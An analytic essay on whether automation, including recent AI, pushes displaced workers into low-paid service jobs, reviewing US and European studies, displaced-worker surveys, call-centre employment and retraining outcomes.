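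Physical work covers much more than service occupations. It includes the work of electricians and surgeons as well as kitchen porters, so a shift towards it is not necessarily a shift into secondary jobs. But most of the better physical jobs require long training, so at first most workers who move would probably go into the worse ones.

Physical work is not permanently safe from automation either. Driving in city traffic was non-routine in 2003, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Firms can also change the surroundings so that a simpler machine can do the work. Autor and colleagues, citing the economist Herbert Simon, noted that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A robot that could not work in a crowded restaurant might work well in a warehouse with marked lanes and standard boxes. A restaurant can also let customers order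 and pay on their phones, which removes part of a waiter's job without a robot.

The cost of robots protects cleaning jobs from automation for longer than the technical difficulty of the work does. A software firm can copy an AI system to a thousand offices almost at once, but a thousand cleaning robots have to be built, delivered and repaired. Robots are also less worth buying when labour is cheap, so if displaced office workers pushed cleaners' pay down, the lower pay would help cleaning jobs last longer.

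## Whether low-paid service employment grew because of automation

If automating routine work pushes people into service jobs, service employment should have grown fastest in places that started with the most routine work. David Autor and David Dorn tested this in the 2013 article that contains their model. They compared 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties where most residents both live and work. Nationally, service occupations' share of the hours worked by people with no college education rose from 12.9 per cent in 1980 to 19.8 per cent in 2005.

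### Places with more routine work

Autor and Dorn used an official dictionary of job descriptions to score each occupation on how much routine work it involved relative to manual and abstract work. They classed the highest-scoring third of employment as routine and calculated the routine share of each zone's work at the start of a decade. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with roughly 0.1 points more growth in the service share of less-educated workers' hours over the next ten years. A zone whose routine share started 7 points higher than another's would therefore have seen its service share grow about 0.7 points more per decade, compared with a national rise of about 2.8 points.

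A zone's routine share might reflect temporary local conditions that also affected its service jobs. Autor and Dorn therefore predicted each zone's share from its industries in 1950, long before most employers had computers, and from how routine the work in those industries was in other states. The effect was no smaller when they used only the predicted share.

Zones with more routine work also adopted more computers, attracted more graduates and had faster earnings growth at both the top and the bottom. Autor and Dorn calculated that most of the national growth in low-paid work disappears if employment and pay in service occupations are held at their 1980 levels.

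Imports do not seem to explain the pattern. In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment fell in places whose industries competed with Chinese goods, whereas in places with a lot of routine work, total employment did not fall but shifted away from middle-paid occupations. However, comparing places cannot show the total national effect of computers, because it misses any effect that was the same everywhere.

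Autor and Dorn's finding that pay rose in service occupations has not held up as well. Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux (2021), in *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level*, also compared commuting zones, but from 1970 to 2010. They measured each zone's exposure by combining its initial mix of industries with the national decline of routine jobs in each industry. Where the initial share of routine jobs was 5.7 percentage points higher, wages over the next decade were 3.3 per cent lower for people with no college education and 2.5 per cent lower for those with less than four years of college. Pay fell in service occupations too.

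Moves into worse-paid occupations or industries explained only 10 to 20 per cent of the wage loss. The rest came from lower pay within occupations, because displaced workers competed for the remaining jobs. Bosquet and colleagues found that routine jobs had paid these workers very little more than manual jobs, so moving from routine to manual work reduced their pay only slightly on average. This counts against the claim that automation pushes people out of good jobs, since many of the routine jobs were apparently not much better paid. Some workers, such as unionised machine operators, may still have lost far more than the average, and the study did not measure job security or promotion. Its main sample also left out part-time workers, although the results were similar when they were included.

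### Who stopped doing routine work

Cortes and colleagues studied the whole population aged 20 to 64, including people without jobs, over the same decades. The share in routine occupations fell from 40.5 per cent in 1979 to 31.2 per cent in 2014, while the share in non-routine manual occupations, mostly service jobs, rose from 8.4 to 12.3 per cent. Routine factory work declined throughout, but routine office work grew until 1989 and then declined.

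A few groups account for most of this. Men who had not finished high school, together with men under 50 who had gone no further, account for 94 per cent of the fall in routine manual work. Women under 50 with a high-school diploma or some college account for most of the decline in routine office work. These are the changes, in percentage points, in what some of these groups were doing:

| Group | Routine manual | Routine office | Non-routine manual | Professional and managerial | Not working |
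|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20–29, high-school diploma, 1979–2014 | −26.4 | +5.2 | +7.8 | −3.8 | +17.2 |
| Men aged 30–49, no diploma, 1979–2014 | −14.3 | +0.6 | +9.0 | −5.0 | +9.6 |
| Women aged 20–29, some college, 1989–2014 | −1.2 | −12.3 | +9.9 | −4.4 | +8.0 |
| Women aged 30–49, high-school diploma, 1989–2014 | −3.3 | −8.9 | +6.3 | −2.1 | +8.0 |

None of these groups moved up into professional work. Young men with a diploma mostly stopped working, while young women with some college were slightly more likely to end up in manual jobs than out of work. If the groups behind the decline of routine work had remained as likely as they were in 1979 to do each kind of work or none, the share of the population in non-routine manual jobs would have risen by 0.85 percentage points instead of 3.85. This is good evidence that the decline in routine work and the growth in service work involved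 the same kinds of people.

However, the table mostly compares successive generations, not the same individuals, since someone aged 25 in 2014 had not been born in 1979. Cortes and colleagues also cite earlier research by two of them, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, showing that most of the decline in routine employment happened in recessions. During a recession, firms may carry out automation they had already planned, but recessions also raise unemployment for reasons unrelated to machines.

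To isolate the effect of automation, the model uses the actual growth of information and communication equipment. By 2014 there was nearly three times as much of this equipment as the trend before 1989 would have implied. In the simplest version, where everyone is equally good at routine and manual work, the share of workers from the key groups in manual jobs rises from 18.4 to 19.8 per cent, compared with an actual 30.9 per cent in 2014. The model came closer on employment, with the share of these groups in work falling from 72.7 to 67.4 per cent, compared with an actual 64.9 per cent.

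When ability at routine work varied between people, the model could produce about half of the shift into manual jobs, but less than a third of the fall in employment. Even that required the extreme assumptions that service pay hardly fell as more workers arrived and that routine pay fell steeply. The amount of equipment would have had to reach more than seven times its trend to match both changes in full. The model already treats machines as perfect replacements for routine workers, which makes the effect of automation as large as possible. But the equipment data may miss some factory machinery, so the model might understate how much automation took place.

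### Automation and wage gaps

Acemoglu and Restrepo give automation a much larger role, but their finding is about pay. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. For each industry, they estimated how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced the share of income going to workers. A group's task displacement was high if many of its members had done routine work in the industries with the largest reductions.

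Between 1980 and 2016, the groups of workers that lost the most tasks to automation had their wages fall relative to other groups. These losses explain 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in wage growth between groups. The relationship hardly changed when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for Chinese imports, the decline of unions and the market power of large firms. Moving work abroad had a similar effect on wages for each task lost, but fewer tasks were lost this way.

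This first estimate leaves out gains that everyone shares and the competition between displaced workers and others. With these included, automation accounts for about half of the changes in relative wages. Among workers who had not finished high school, it lowered men's real wages by 8.8 per cent and women's by 2.3 per cent. These men's real earnings fell by about 15 per cent in total. Automation raised productivity by only 3.4 per cent over the whole period, so there was little extra output to compensate the workers who lost out.

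The estimate of 50 to 70 per cent covers only wage gaps between groups, so it does not show that automation caused most wage inequality. It leaves out the differences in pay, which can be large, between men of the same age, education and background. Workers can also lose tasks without losing their jobs, so automation could have reduced many people's pay, as Acemoglu and Restrepo find, while accounting for only a modest part of the movement into service jobs, as Cortes and colleagues find.

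### Doubts about American job polarisation

Critics have also asked whether low-paid work grew at all. *Don't Blame the Robots* (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt, 2013) reports that low-wage occupations made up 21.1 per cent of American employment in 1979, 19.7 per cent in 1999 and 20.0 per cent in 2007. Service occupations' share rose by just 2.1 percentage points over those 28 years, mostly after 2000. Middle-wage occupations had been losing share since the 1950s, well before most offices had computers. The growth was chiefly in high-wage occupations, which rose from 20.9 per cent of employment in 1959 to 34.0 per cent in 2007 (Mishel et al., 2013).

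Pay in service occupations did not rise with their share of employment either. Nearly all of the pay growth took place in the late 1990s, when the share was flat. In the 2000s the share rose but pay fell, which suggests that the share rose because more people were competing for the work, rather than because customers wanted much more of it. Mishel and colleagues took no position on whether computers had caused job polarisation, but they argued that polarisation could not explain the rise in wage inequality.

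In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) sorted individual workers by real hourly wage, using the same thresholds for every year from 1973 to 2018. The share earning middle wages fell, while the share at the top rose markedly and the share at the bottom declined slightly. Women had moved toward higher wages since the early 1980s, while men moved toward lower wages during the 1980s and then up a little between 1992 and 2003.

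Hunt and Nunn then repeated the usual analysis by occupation and found that the share of low-wage occupations rose only from 2002 to 2012. They attributed the earlier growth that others had found to a change in the official occupation codes in 2000. For example, if the old codes counted some kitchen supervisors as managers and the new ones count them as food service workers, the service share rises even though nobody has changed jobs. Because computers had spread and wage inequality had risen well before 2002, Hunt and Nunn concluded that automation could not have caused both the growth of low-wage occupations and the rise in inequality.

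The change in codes is a serious problem for measuring national trends, but it matters less for Autor and Dorn's comparison between zones, because the new codes applied everywhere at once. The timing is also weaker evidence than Hunt and Nunn suggest, because computers kept getting cheaper after 2002 and Autor and Dorn's model does not predict when workers should start moving into services.

A better reply is that less-educated workers can become more likely to hold service jobs even while the service share of all jobs falls, because there are fewer less-educated workers. Suppose 60 of 100 workers have no college education, and 15 of those 60 fill all the service jobs. A generation later, only 40 have no college education, and 14 of them fill all the service jobs. The service share of all jobs has fallen from 15 to 14 per cent, but a less-educated worker's chance of being in a service job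 has risen from 25 to 35 per cent. Hunt and Nunn accept that something like this has happened, since low-wage occupations make up a growing share of the work done by people without a college education. Consistent with this, Cortes and colleagues find that non-routine manual work would have grown by 6.6 points, rather than the actual 3.9, if the population's mix of age, sex and education had stayed at its 1979 level.

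This reply has its own weakness, since the service share among less educated people can rise without anyone moving into a service job. Suppose the 20 people who now go to college would all have had routine jobs otherwise, and the same 15 people work in services as before. The service share among the remaining 40 is then 37.5 per cent. People who would have done well anyway are probably more likely to go to college, so part of the rise in the service share among the less educated may come from a change in who belongs to that group. Hunt and Nunn also checked whether rising age and education had concealed a growing share of low-wage workers, and found no sign of it.

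Occupation averages are a poor guide to what people earn. Hunt and Nunn found that 86 per cent of the increase in American wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within detailed occupations. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had average wages as low as those of the worst-paid tenth of workers. By 2015, Autor had become more cautious about pay, writing in a passage Hunt and Nunn quote that changes in employment would not generally "culminate in wage polarization except in tight labor markets". Service pay rose in the late 1990s, when unemployment was very low.

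### Ranking jobs in Europe

Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons reported job polarisation across much of Western Europe in *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014). In 16 countries combined, the lowest-paid occupations gained 3.7 percentage points of employment share between 1993 and 2010 and the highest-paid gained 5.6, while those in the middle lost 9.3. They attributed this mainly to the automation of routine work and, to a lesser extent, to moving work abroad.

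Oesch and Piccitto (2019), in *The Polarization Myth*, disagreed. They used European labour force surveys for Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between 1992 and 2015, and included groups that economists often leave out, such as farm workers, the self-employed, migrants and civil servants. They ranked occupations separately by pay, education, prestige and job satisfaction, and divided each ranking into fifths. In Germany, Spain and Sweden, good jobs grew most and bad jobs least on all four rankings. The United Kingdom showed job polarisation by pay, but upgrading on the other three measures.

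The choice of ranking matters because some jobs pay more than their educational requirements would suggest, and others less. Car assemblers may need little schooling but earn a decent wage because their plants have expensive machinery and strong unions. Care work often requires more training and pays less. A small invented economy shows the effect:

| Occupation | Jobs before | Jobs after | Rank by pay | Rank by education |
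|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers | 30 | 20 | Middle | Bottom |
| Care workers | 30 | 33 | Bottom | Middle |
| Professionals | 40 | 47 | Top | Top |

When jobs are ranked by pay, employment has grown at the bottom and top and shrunk in the middle, a pattern called job polarisation. Ranking them by education instead shows that employment has shrunk at the bottom and grown at every level above it. Pay is the more useful ranking for judging whether workers lose out, such as an assembler who has to become a care worker, although none of the four rankings directly measures job security or promotion. Education is also an imperfect guide to how skilled a job is, because it measures the schooling of the people who do the job, so café work looks more skilled if underemployed graduates take café jobs.

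Oesch and Piccitto counted only people working at least 20 hours a week, so their main results miss many small part-time jobs. They ran an extra check for Germany with an eight-hour minimum because very short jobs had become common there. Higher-quality jobs grew substantially in any case, from 20 per cent of employment in the early 1990s to 30 per cent in 2015, according to Oesch and Piccitto's *Are intermediate jobs disappearing?*

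The two sides also agree more than their titles imply, since both find that routine jobs declined. Office clerks and production workers lost ground in all four of Oesch and Piccitto's countries. *Upgrading or polarization?*, an earlier study of Britain, Germany, Spain and Switzerland, found by far the most growth among managers and professionals, but it also found that clerks and production workers declined relative to service workers at the bottom. Low-paid service jobs did not necessarily replace the routine jobs lost across Europe.

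Labour supply may explain much of the difference between countries. Oesch found that Britain and Denmark both halved unemployment among less-educated people between 1995 and 2008, but low-end service jobs grew only in Britain. In Denmark, fewer people were looking for such work because education levels had risen. Migration could increase the number of people looking for it. Oesch and Piccitto point to the many Eastern Europeans who took low-paid service jobs in Britain after the European Union expanded in 2004. They also cite Erik Olin Wright and Rachel Dwyer's finding that Hispanic immigrants filled two-thirds of the new jobs in the lowest tier of the American labour market during the 1990s. A country can therefore add many low-paid service jobs even if relatively few former clerks and machine operators take them.

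### Low-paid work since 2010

In the United States, the growth of low-paid service work has since stopped. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers examined more than a century of occupational data in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025). They found that employment had fallen in low-paid as well as middle-paid occupations and grown in high-paid ones, so the labour market was no longer polarising. Retail sales employment had fallen by about a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping, while the share of jobs in science, technology and engineering had risen by more than half since 2010.

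Pay at the bottom also rose unusually fast after the pandemic. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew initially estimated that the rise had reversed about a quarter of the increase in American wage inequality since 1980. The largest gains went to young workers without a college education, who were also changing jobs more often. Pay rose faster in states where employers struggled more to find staff.

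Autor and his colleagues attribute this to competition between employers. A restaurant can pay 12 dollars an hour while others pay 14 if its staff don't hear about the better jobs or doubt that they would get one. Once every restaurant in town is short of cooks, they can easily move, and the low-paying restaurant has to raise its wages or lose its staff. The researchers found that low-paid workers had become more likely to leave employers that paid badly. Some therefore moved to better jobs without their skills changing, as the dual theorists would have expected when good jobs became easier to get.

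Minimum wages contributed more to wage gains for low-paid workers before the pandemic, when many states raised theirs. They cannot account for most of the later gains, because the lowest wages also rose quickly in states that kept the federal minimum of 7.25 dollars, unchanged since 2009. A legal minimum stays in place during a recession, but the pressure on employers to raise pay eases as soon as jobs become scarce. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Wage Growth Tracker*, wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers peaked at above 7 per cent a year around the end of 2022. By mid-2025 it had fallen below that of the highest-paid quarter.

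A large inflow of displaced workers should have increased service employment and held down wages, but in the years after the pandemic nearly the opposite happened. Automation may still have pushed some people into service work while a shortage of staff outweighed the effect on wages. But the trend that Autor and Dorn set out to explain in 2013 had ended.

### Machines in low-paid jobs

Automation can also eliminate low-paid jobs. Economists can study this by looking at rises in the minimum wage, which make low-paid workers more expensive while the available technology stays the same. If employers then cut cashiers but not cleaners, it is probably because machines can replace cashiers.

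In a 2019 study, Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found that after minimum wages rose, employment fell in low-paid jobs with routine mental tasks, such as operating a till, relative to other low-paid jobs. Employers added enough other low-paid jobs to keep the total loss small. Automation moved people who had been in the routine jobs into other low-paid work, and they did worse on pay.

Aaronson and Phelan's next study, *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (2020), found that automation had sped up after the 2008 financial crisis and spread to a wider range of routine low-wage jobs. Jobs that involve dealing with people were still growing, but no longer enough to make up for the routine jobs lost. The losses were clearest among minority workers, who lost more of the routine jobs and gained fewer of the new ones.

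## Where displaced workers go

Comparing places or generations often doesn't show whether laid-off clerks or new workers took the additional service jobs. To find out, economists follow the same people for years, through repeated surveys or tax and social security records.

Results depend heavily on which workers a study follows. Suppose 20 of an occupation's 100 workers lose their jobs to automation and then earn 20 per cent less, while the other 80 earn the same as before. The average loss is 20 per cent among the laid-off workers but 4 per cent across the whole occupation. This explains some of the apparent disagreement between European studies, which often follow whole occupations or firms, and American ones, which more often follow people after a layoff.

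### Workers in shrinking occupations

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) follows American workers in routine jobs from 1976 to 2007, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Among those who left routine work, the more able tended to move up into professional and managerial jobs, and the less able into non-routine manual jobs, most of which are service jobs. The pay advantage of routine occupations also shrank over the period, so workers who stayed in them lost ground too.

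For up to two years, workers who moved into manual jobs had slower wage growth than those who stayed in routine ones. But Cortes (2019), in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, reports that over longer periods, men who stayed in routine jobs had much slower wage growth than men who left, even those who left for lower-skilled manual work.

Workers who move to a lower-paid job can earn less in total for years, even if their wages then grow faster. For example, a clerk earning 600 a week might be able to stay and get rises of 0.5 per cent a year, or move to a service job at 540 with rises of 2 per cent. The service job would pay more after a little over seven years, but the clerk would still earn less over the first ten years by moving. The men who moved may also have been those who expected to do well in manual work, and many probably changed jobs by choice,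 so their wages may not show what happens to workers who are laid off. Wage comparisons also leave out people who stopped working, and Cortes and colleagues found that the groups that left routine work account for much of the rise in non-employment.

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin and colleagues, 2023) uses Swedish government records to compare the total earnings, from 1986 to 2013, of people whose occupations later shrank with those of similar people whose occupations did not. Occupational decline cost the average worker between 2 and 5 per cent of total earnings, or about half a year's to a year and a half's pay over the 28 years. Part of the loss came from lower pay while working, and the rest from fewer years in employment and more time unemployed or retraining.

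An average loss of 5 per cent makes a mass move into much worse jobs unlikely. If the whole loss had fallen on people whose earnings halved for the entire period, they would have made up only one in ten of the workers affected, unless large gains by others offset further losses. But workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost the most, at 8 to 11 per cent, or two to three years' pay.

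Sweden's unions, benefits and public retraining may have limited the damage. Gradual decline also gives people time to leave before their employer dismisses them. A sudden wave of layoffs could harm an occupation's workers more, even if it removed the same number of jobs.

### Workers at firms that automate

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) studied German workers in the two decades after 1994. Manufacturing employment fell in regions whose industries installed many robots, but new service jobs offset the loss. Regional totals alone would make it look as if factory workers had moved into services.

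In the individual records, however, factory workers in robot-using industries became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role at the same plant, and by several measures the new roles were better than the old ones. Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market, because factories hired fewer of them. In an earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot had eliminated two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in total. They also found that workers who stayed, particularly machine operators, earned less than they otherwise would have.

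Robots moved few German factory workers into insecure, low-paid jobs without prospects, although they seem to have reduced pay in some better jobs. German unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff inside a firm, may have accepted lower pay in return for job security. Employers in other countries might have dismissed the same workers.

Dutch employers shed some workers when they automated. In *Automatic Reaction* (2019), James Bessen and colleagues used firms' reported spending on automation from 2000 to 2016, in every private industry except finance. They compared established staff at firms that spent at least three times their usual amount in a year with staff at similar firms that automated later. After such a year, workers were more likely to leave the firm and spent fewer days in work. Over five years they lost, on average, a total of about 8 per cent of one year's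 earnings, or 3,200 euros for someone earning 40,000 euros a year, and state benefits replaced only part of that.

Daily pay hardly changed, so most of the loss came from time without work rather than from lower-paid jobs. Older and longer-serving staff lost the most. The average again includes everyone who kept their job, and daily pay does not show whether the next job was secure or offered prospects. Still, average daily pay would probably have fallen noticeably if most of those who left had moved from good office jobs to cleaning or kitchen work.

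The Dutch comparison also leaves out workers who lose their jobs because a competitor automated. When one firm automates and undercuts a rival, the rival may have to close, and its workers lose their jobs even though their own employer never automated.

### After a layoff

American studies of laid-off workers find larger losses. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. It combines the Displaced Worker Supplement, the household survey behind the official American displacement figures, with data on the skills employers asked for in online job advertisements.

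Their explanation concerns what happens when people look for a new job. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job because her employer goes bankrupt. Other firms still want bookkeepers, but now expect them to know software she has never used. She therefore takes a lower-paid job in an occupation where her existing skills are enough. Automation didn't cause her to lose her old job, but it is part of the reason her new one pays less. A survey limited to why people lost their jobs would miss this effect, and so would a comparison limited to firms that automated.

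Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, followed people for longer. They tracked more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never been displaced.

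Workers from the disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their real earnings fell by over 3 percentage points more when they returned to work. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Roughly half of the 10-point gap is therefore associated with losing a job for any reason. For example, if a worker earning 900 a week would have reached 1,080 without a layoff, a displaced worker from another occupation would reach about 1,035 and one from a disrupted occupation about 990.

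Technology did not necessarily cause the remaining half. Mei and Rindels classified workers by occupation, so a machinist whose plant moved abroad could count as displaced by technology. People in disrupted occupations may also have differed from other displaced workers in ways that affected their later pay.

Mei and Rindels attribute the losses mainly to occupational downgrading. The displaced workers in the Goldman study tended to move into jobs that were more routine than their old ones and needed fewer analytical and social skills, which is surprising because in Autor and Dorn's model people leave routine work for non-routine service jobs. A bookkeeper who becomes an invoice clerk, for example, has moved down within office work, and software may well take over the new job too. That risk could help explain why people displaced by technology remained more likely than other displaced workers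 to become unemployed again.

Recessions added about three weeks to the extra time that technology-displaced workers spent looking for a job. They also added about 5 percentage points to these workers' extra risk of another spell of unemployment, and about the same to their extra risk of leaving the labour force.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other people displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily, often moving into jobs with more analytical work. But people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 still accumulated less wealth than those who kept their jobs, largely because they bought homes later.

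### Pay in the next job

In its most recent Displaced Worker Supplement, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million workers displaced from 2023 to 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held their jobs for at least three years. In January 2026, 66 per cent of these longer-serving workers had a job, 18 per cent were unemployed and 16 per cent had left the labour force.

The group includes about 1.9 million people who had lost a full-time job as an employee and found work again. Of these, 82 per cent had another full-time job as an employee, 10 per cent worked part-time for an employer and 8 per cent were self-employed or worked unpaid in a family business. Earnings are available for most of those back in full-time jobs. About 49 per cent of them earned at least as much as before, 24 per cent had lost less than a fifth of their pay and 27 per cent had lost a fifth or more.

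| Industry of the lost full-time job | Now earning less | Earning at least 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 51% | 27% |
| Manufacturing | 56% | 33% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 45% | 35% |
| Financial activities | 52% | 29% |
| Professional and business services | 43% | 30% |
| Education and health services | 60% | 14% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few people. The survey covers about 60,000 households, so only a few dozen respondents represent the 99,000 former finance and property workers in the table.

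If the people who did not report their earnings resemble those who did, about 23 of every 100 who found work again had a full-time job that paid at least a fifth less. Another 10 worked part-time, some of them perhaps by choice. Up to a third had therefore taken a clear cut in pay or hours, while about 40 in 100 had full-time jobs that paid as well as their old ones or better. A large pay cut does not prove that someone moved into a secondary job, because a person whose pay falls from 1,500 a week to 1,200 may have kept every other advantage of the old job. The published tables also do not give the occupation of the new job, so they cannot show how many people went into service work.

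About 36 per cent of people who had lost office and administrative jobs were not working in January 2026, almost the same as the 35 per cent of former production workers. But most of the office workers without work were still looking for a job (30 per cent of all former office workers, against 7 per cent who had left the labour force). Among former production workers, 13 per cent were looking and 22 per cent had left the labour force. Many former office workers may therefore not have found their next job yet, and some could still end up in worse jobs as their savings run out. They might also have lost their jobs more recently than the production workers, which would leave more of them unemployed in January.

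The share of re-employed full-time workers who earned at least as much as before fell to 49 per cent, from about 62 per cent in the previous survey. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, presents this fall in connection with AI, but the figure covers everyone who lost a long-held full-time job, including factory workers and nurses. The previous survey also coincided with the unusually strong job market after the pandemic, so a weaker market could account for much of the fall.

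### The first layoffs from AI-exposed jobs

Goldman Sachs used the same survey to look at AI more directly. In an October 2026 note, Mei analysed more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. According to Lichtenberg, those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. Mei considered both effects similar in size to those of earlier technologies.

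Older workers again had more trouble. People aged 35 and over from AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, compared with about three weeks longer for younger people. The older group also went through more temporary jobs before finding full-time work, and more of them had a second job alongside the new full-time one. Temporary jobs and second jobs are signs of insecure or inadequate work, so this is some evidence that older workers had moved towards the secondary part of the market. But an older worker with a mortgage might take a temporary job for income while looking for a permanent one.

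The new jobs that people found also tended to be exposed to AI. This fits the earlier finding that displaced workers often stay close to their old line of work. It also makes a large move into cleaning or catering unlikely so far, because those occupations have low exposure. An analyst who becomes an administrator may still have taken a large pay cut, and could be laid off again if AI takes over administrative work too. Another analyst might equally have found a job much like the old one, at an employer that uses AI to help its staff.

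It is too early to make much of these results. The survey took place in January 2026, so only people who had lost their jobs around the start of 2025 had been out of work for a year. The one-year figure must depend on this small group or on a projection from shorter spells of unemployment. Goldman says it is too soon to judge differences by education or place, and nobody can yet know how these workers' pay will change over ten years.

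The cause is also uncertain, because the survey records which occupation people lost but not whether AI contributed to the loss. Many exposed jobs are in finance and in professional and technical services, and a hiring slump in those industries would lengthen the search for work even if no employer had used AI. Employers cited AI for 120,136 of the job cuts they announced in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 per cent of the total. Even if they carried out all of those cuts and named the cause honestly, AI would account for a small part of displacement, because close to 1.9 million people lose their jobs in nine months at the average rate of the previous three years.

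The survey also covers only people who had a job to lose, so it leaves out anyone employers never hired.

### Call centres

Call centres are a difficult case for the claim because the work is highly exposed to AI, but many of the jobs were never primary ones (secure, well-paid jobs with prospects). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* cites an estimate by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, that 86 per cent of customer service representatives' tasks have high potential for automation. American call-centre workers earn an average of about 2,866 dollars a month, or 660 a week, which is low pay by the usual threshold.

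People rarely stay long in call-centre work. In a government survey that has followed about 9,000 Americans born between 1980 and 1984 through their working lives, the median stay was less than a year. About 8 per cent had done such work at some point, but fewer than 2 per cent were doing it at any one time. Roughly three-quarters of those who had worked in a call centre had done so only once. About half of the moves out of call centres were into sales or other office work.

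Where staff turnover is high, an employer can automate without dismissing anyone. A call centre with 1,000 staff that loses 40 per cent of them a year can shrink by 200 in six months by not replacing those who leave. None of them counts as a displaced worker, and most would have left anyway. The people who would have filled the 200 vacancies lose out. For many of them the alternative is another insecure, low-paid job, so automation may change which of these jobs they take or leave them without work.

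In poorer countries, however, call centre work can lead to an office career, though not necessarily within one firm. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, describes call centres as a long-reliable route into formal office work for people in middle- and lower-income countries. Losing call centre jobs could therefore close a route to primary jobs, even where the call centre jobs themselves had few of the advantages of primary jobs.

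By October 2026, the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 for which Revelio had figures. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office employment until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing.

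In these middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of call centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, software and data, or work with existing business customers, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher than in call centres. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who left by choice. Without comparable figures from before the chatbots arrived, we cannot tell whether AI led people to worse jobs than they would otherwise have found. Revelio also relies heavily on online professional profiles, so it may undercount people who moved into jobs such as cleaning, who have little reason to update one.

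By contrast, Rogelberg reports that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to the country's industry association. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI makes each call cheaper to handle, so companies serve more customers and need more staff. This requires demand to grow faster than productivity. If AI halves the staff time needed for each call, a company needs more staff only if it handles more than twice as many calls.

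Slok also notes that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9 per cent in 2021 to about 5 per cent in July 2026. The fall is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because unemployment in 2021 was still high after the pandemic and call-centre workers are only a small part of the labour force. Much of the growth in call-centre employment also came before chatbots could do the work.

The Philippine and global figures are compatible if companies are moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones. Filipino call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, so a firm can cut costs by moving calls to Manila instead of automating them. It can also do both, using software to answer the simple questions and sending the rest abroad. An American who loses a call-centre job may therefore have lost it to trade, automation or both. Their next job will probably be much the same either way.

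### What retraining changed

If people move into worse jobs because they lack the skills employers want, retraining should help. Most federal retraining in the United States comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a 2014 law that pays for job-search help, career advice and some training. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million completed periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023. In 84 per cent of them, the participant was unemployed at the start.

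They scored each participant's outcome as follows:

score = 0.5 × change in pay + 0.25 × fall in routine cognitive work + 0.25 × fall in routine manual work

Each part of the score was rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a person who returned to the same occupation at the same pay would score zero. The average score was 0.05 and the median was 0.01. The pay part averaged 0.11 and the two routine-work parts each averaged 0.01, so nearly all the improvement came from pay. Among participants with suitable records, 27 per cent returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry.

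In a random tenth of the data, Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the score for only 22,972 periods, or about 1 in 100. They needed earnings from both before and after the programme, which excluded people who dropped out or remained unemployed, so the true results were probably worse than those in these records.

Only about 5 per cent of participants received training. The others got lighter help, such as career advice or job matching, so the data are better evidence about job-search help than about retraining.

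People who received training had better results, and more than three-quarters earned more afterwards. About 39 per cent moved to jobs with less routine cognitive work and 29 per cent to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with about 22 per cent of those without training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight improvement, which seems to understate the gap between 22 and 39 per cent. But the trained participants had chosen to train, were younger, and had earned only about half as much as the others beforehand, so they had more room to improve.

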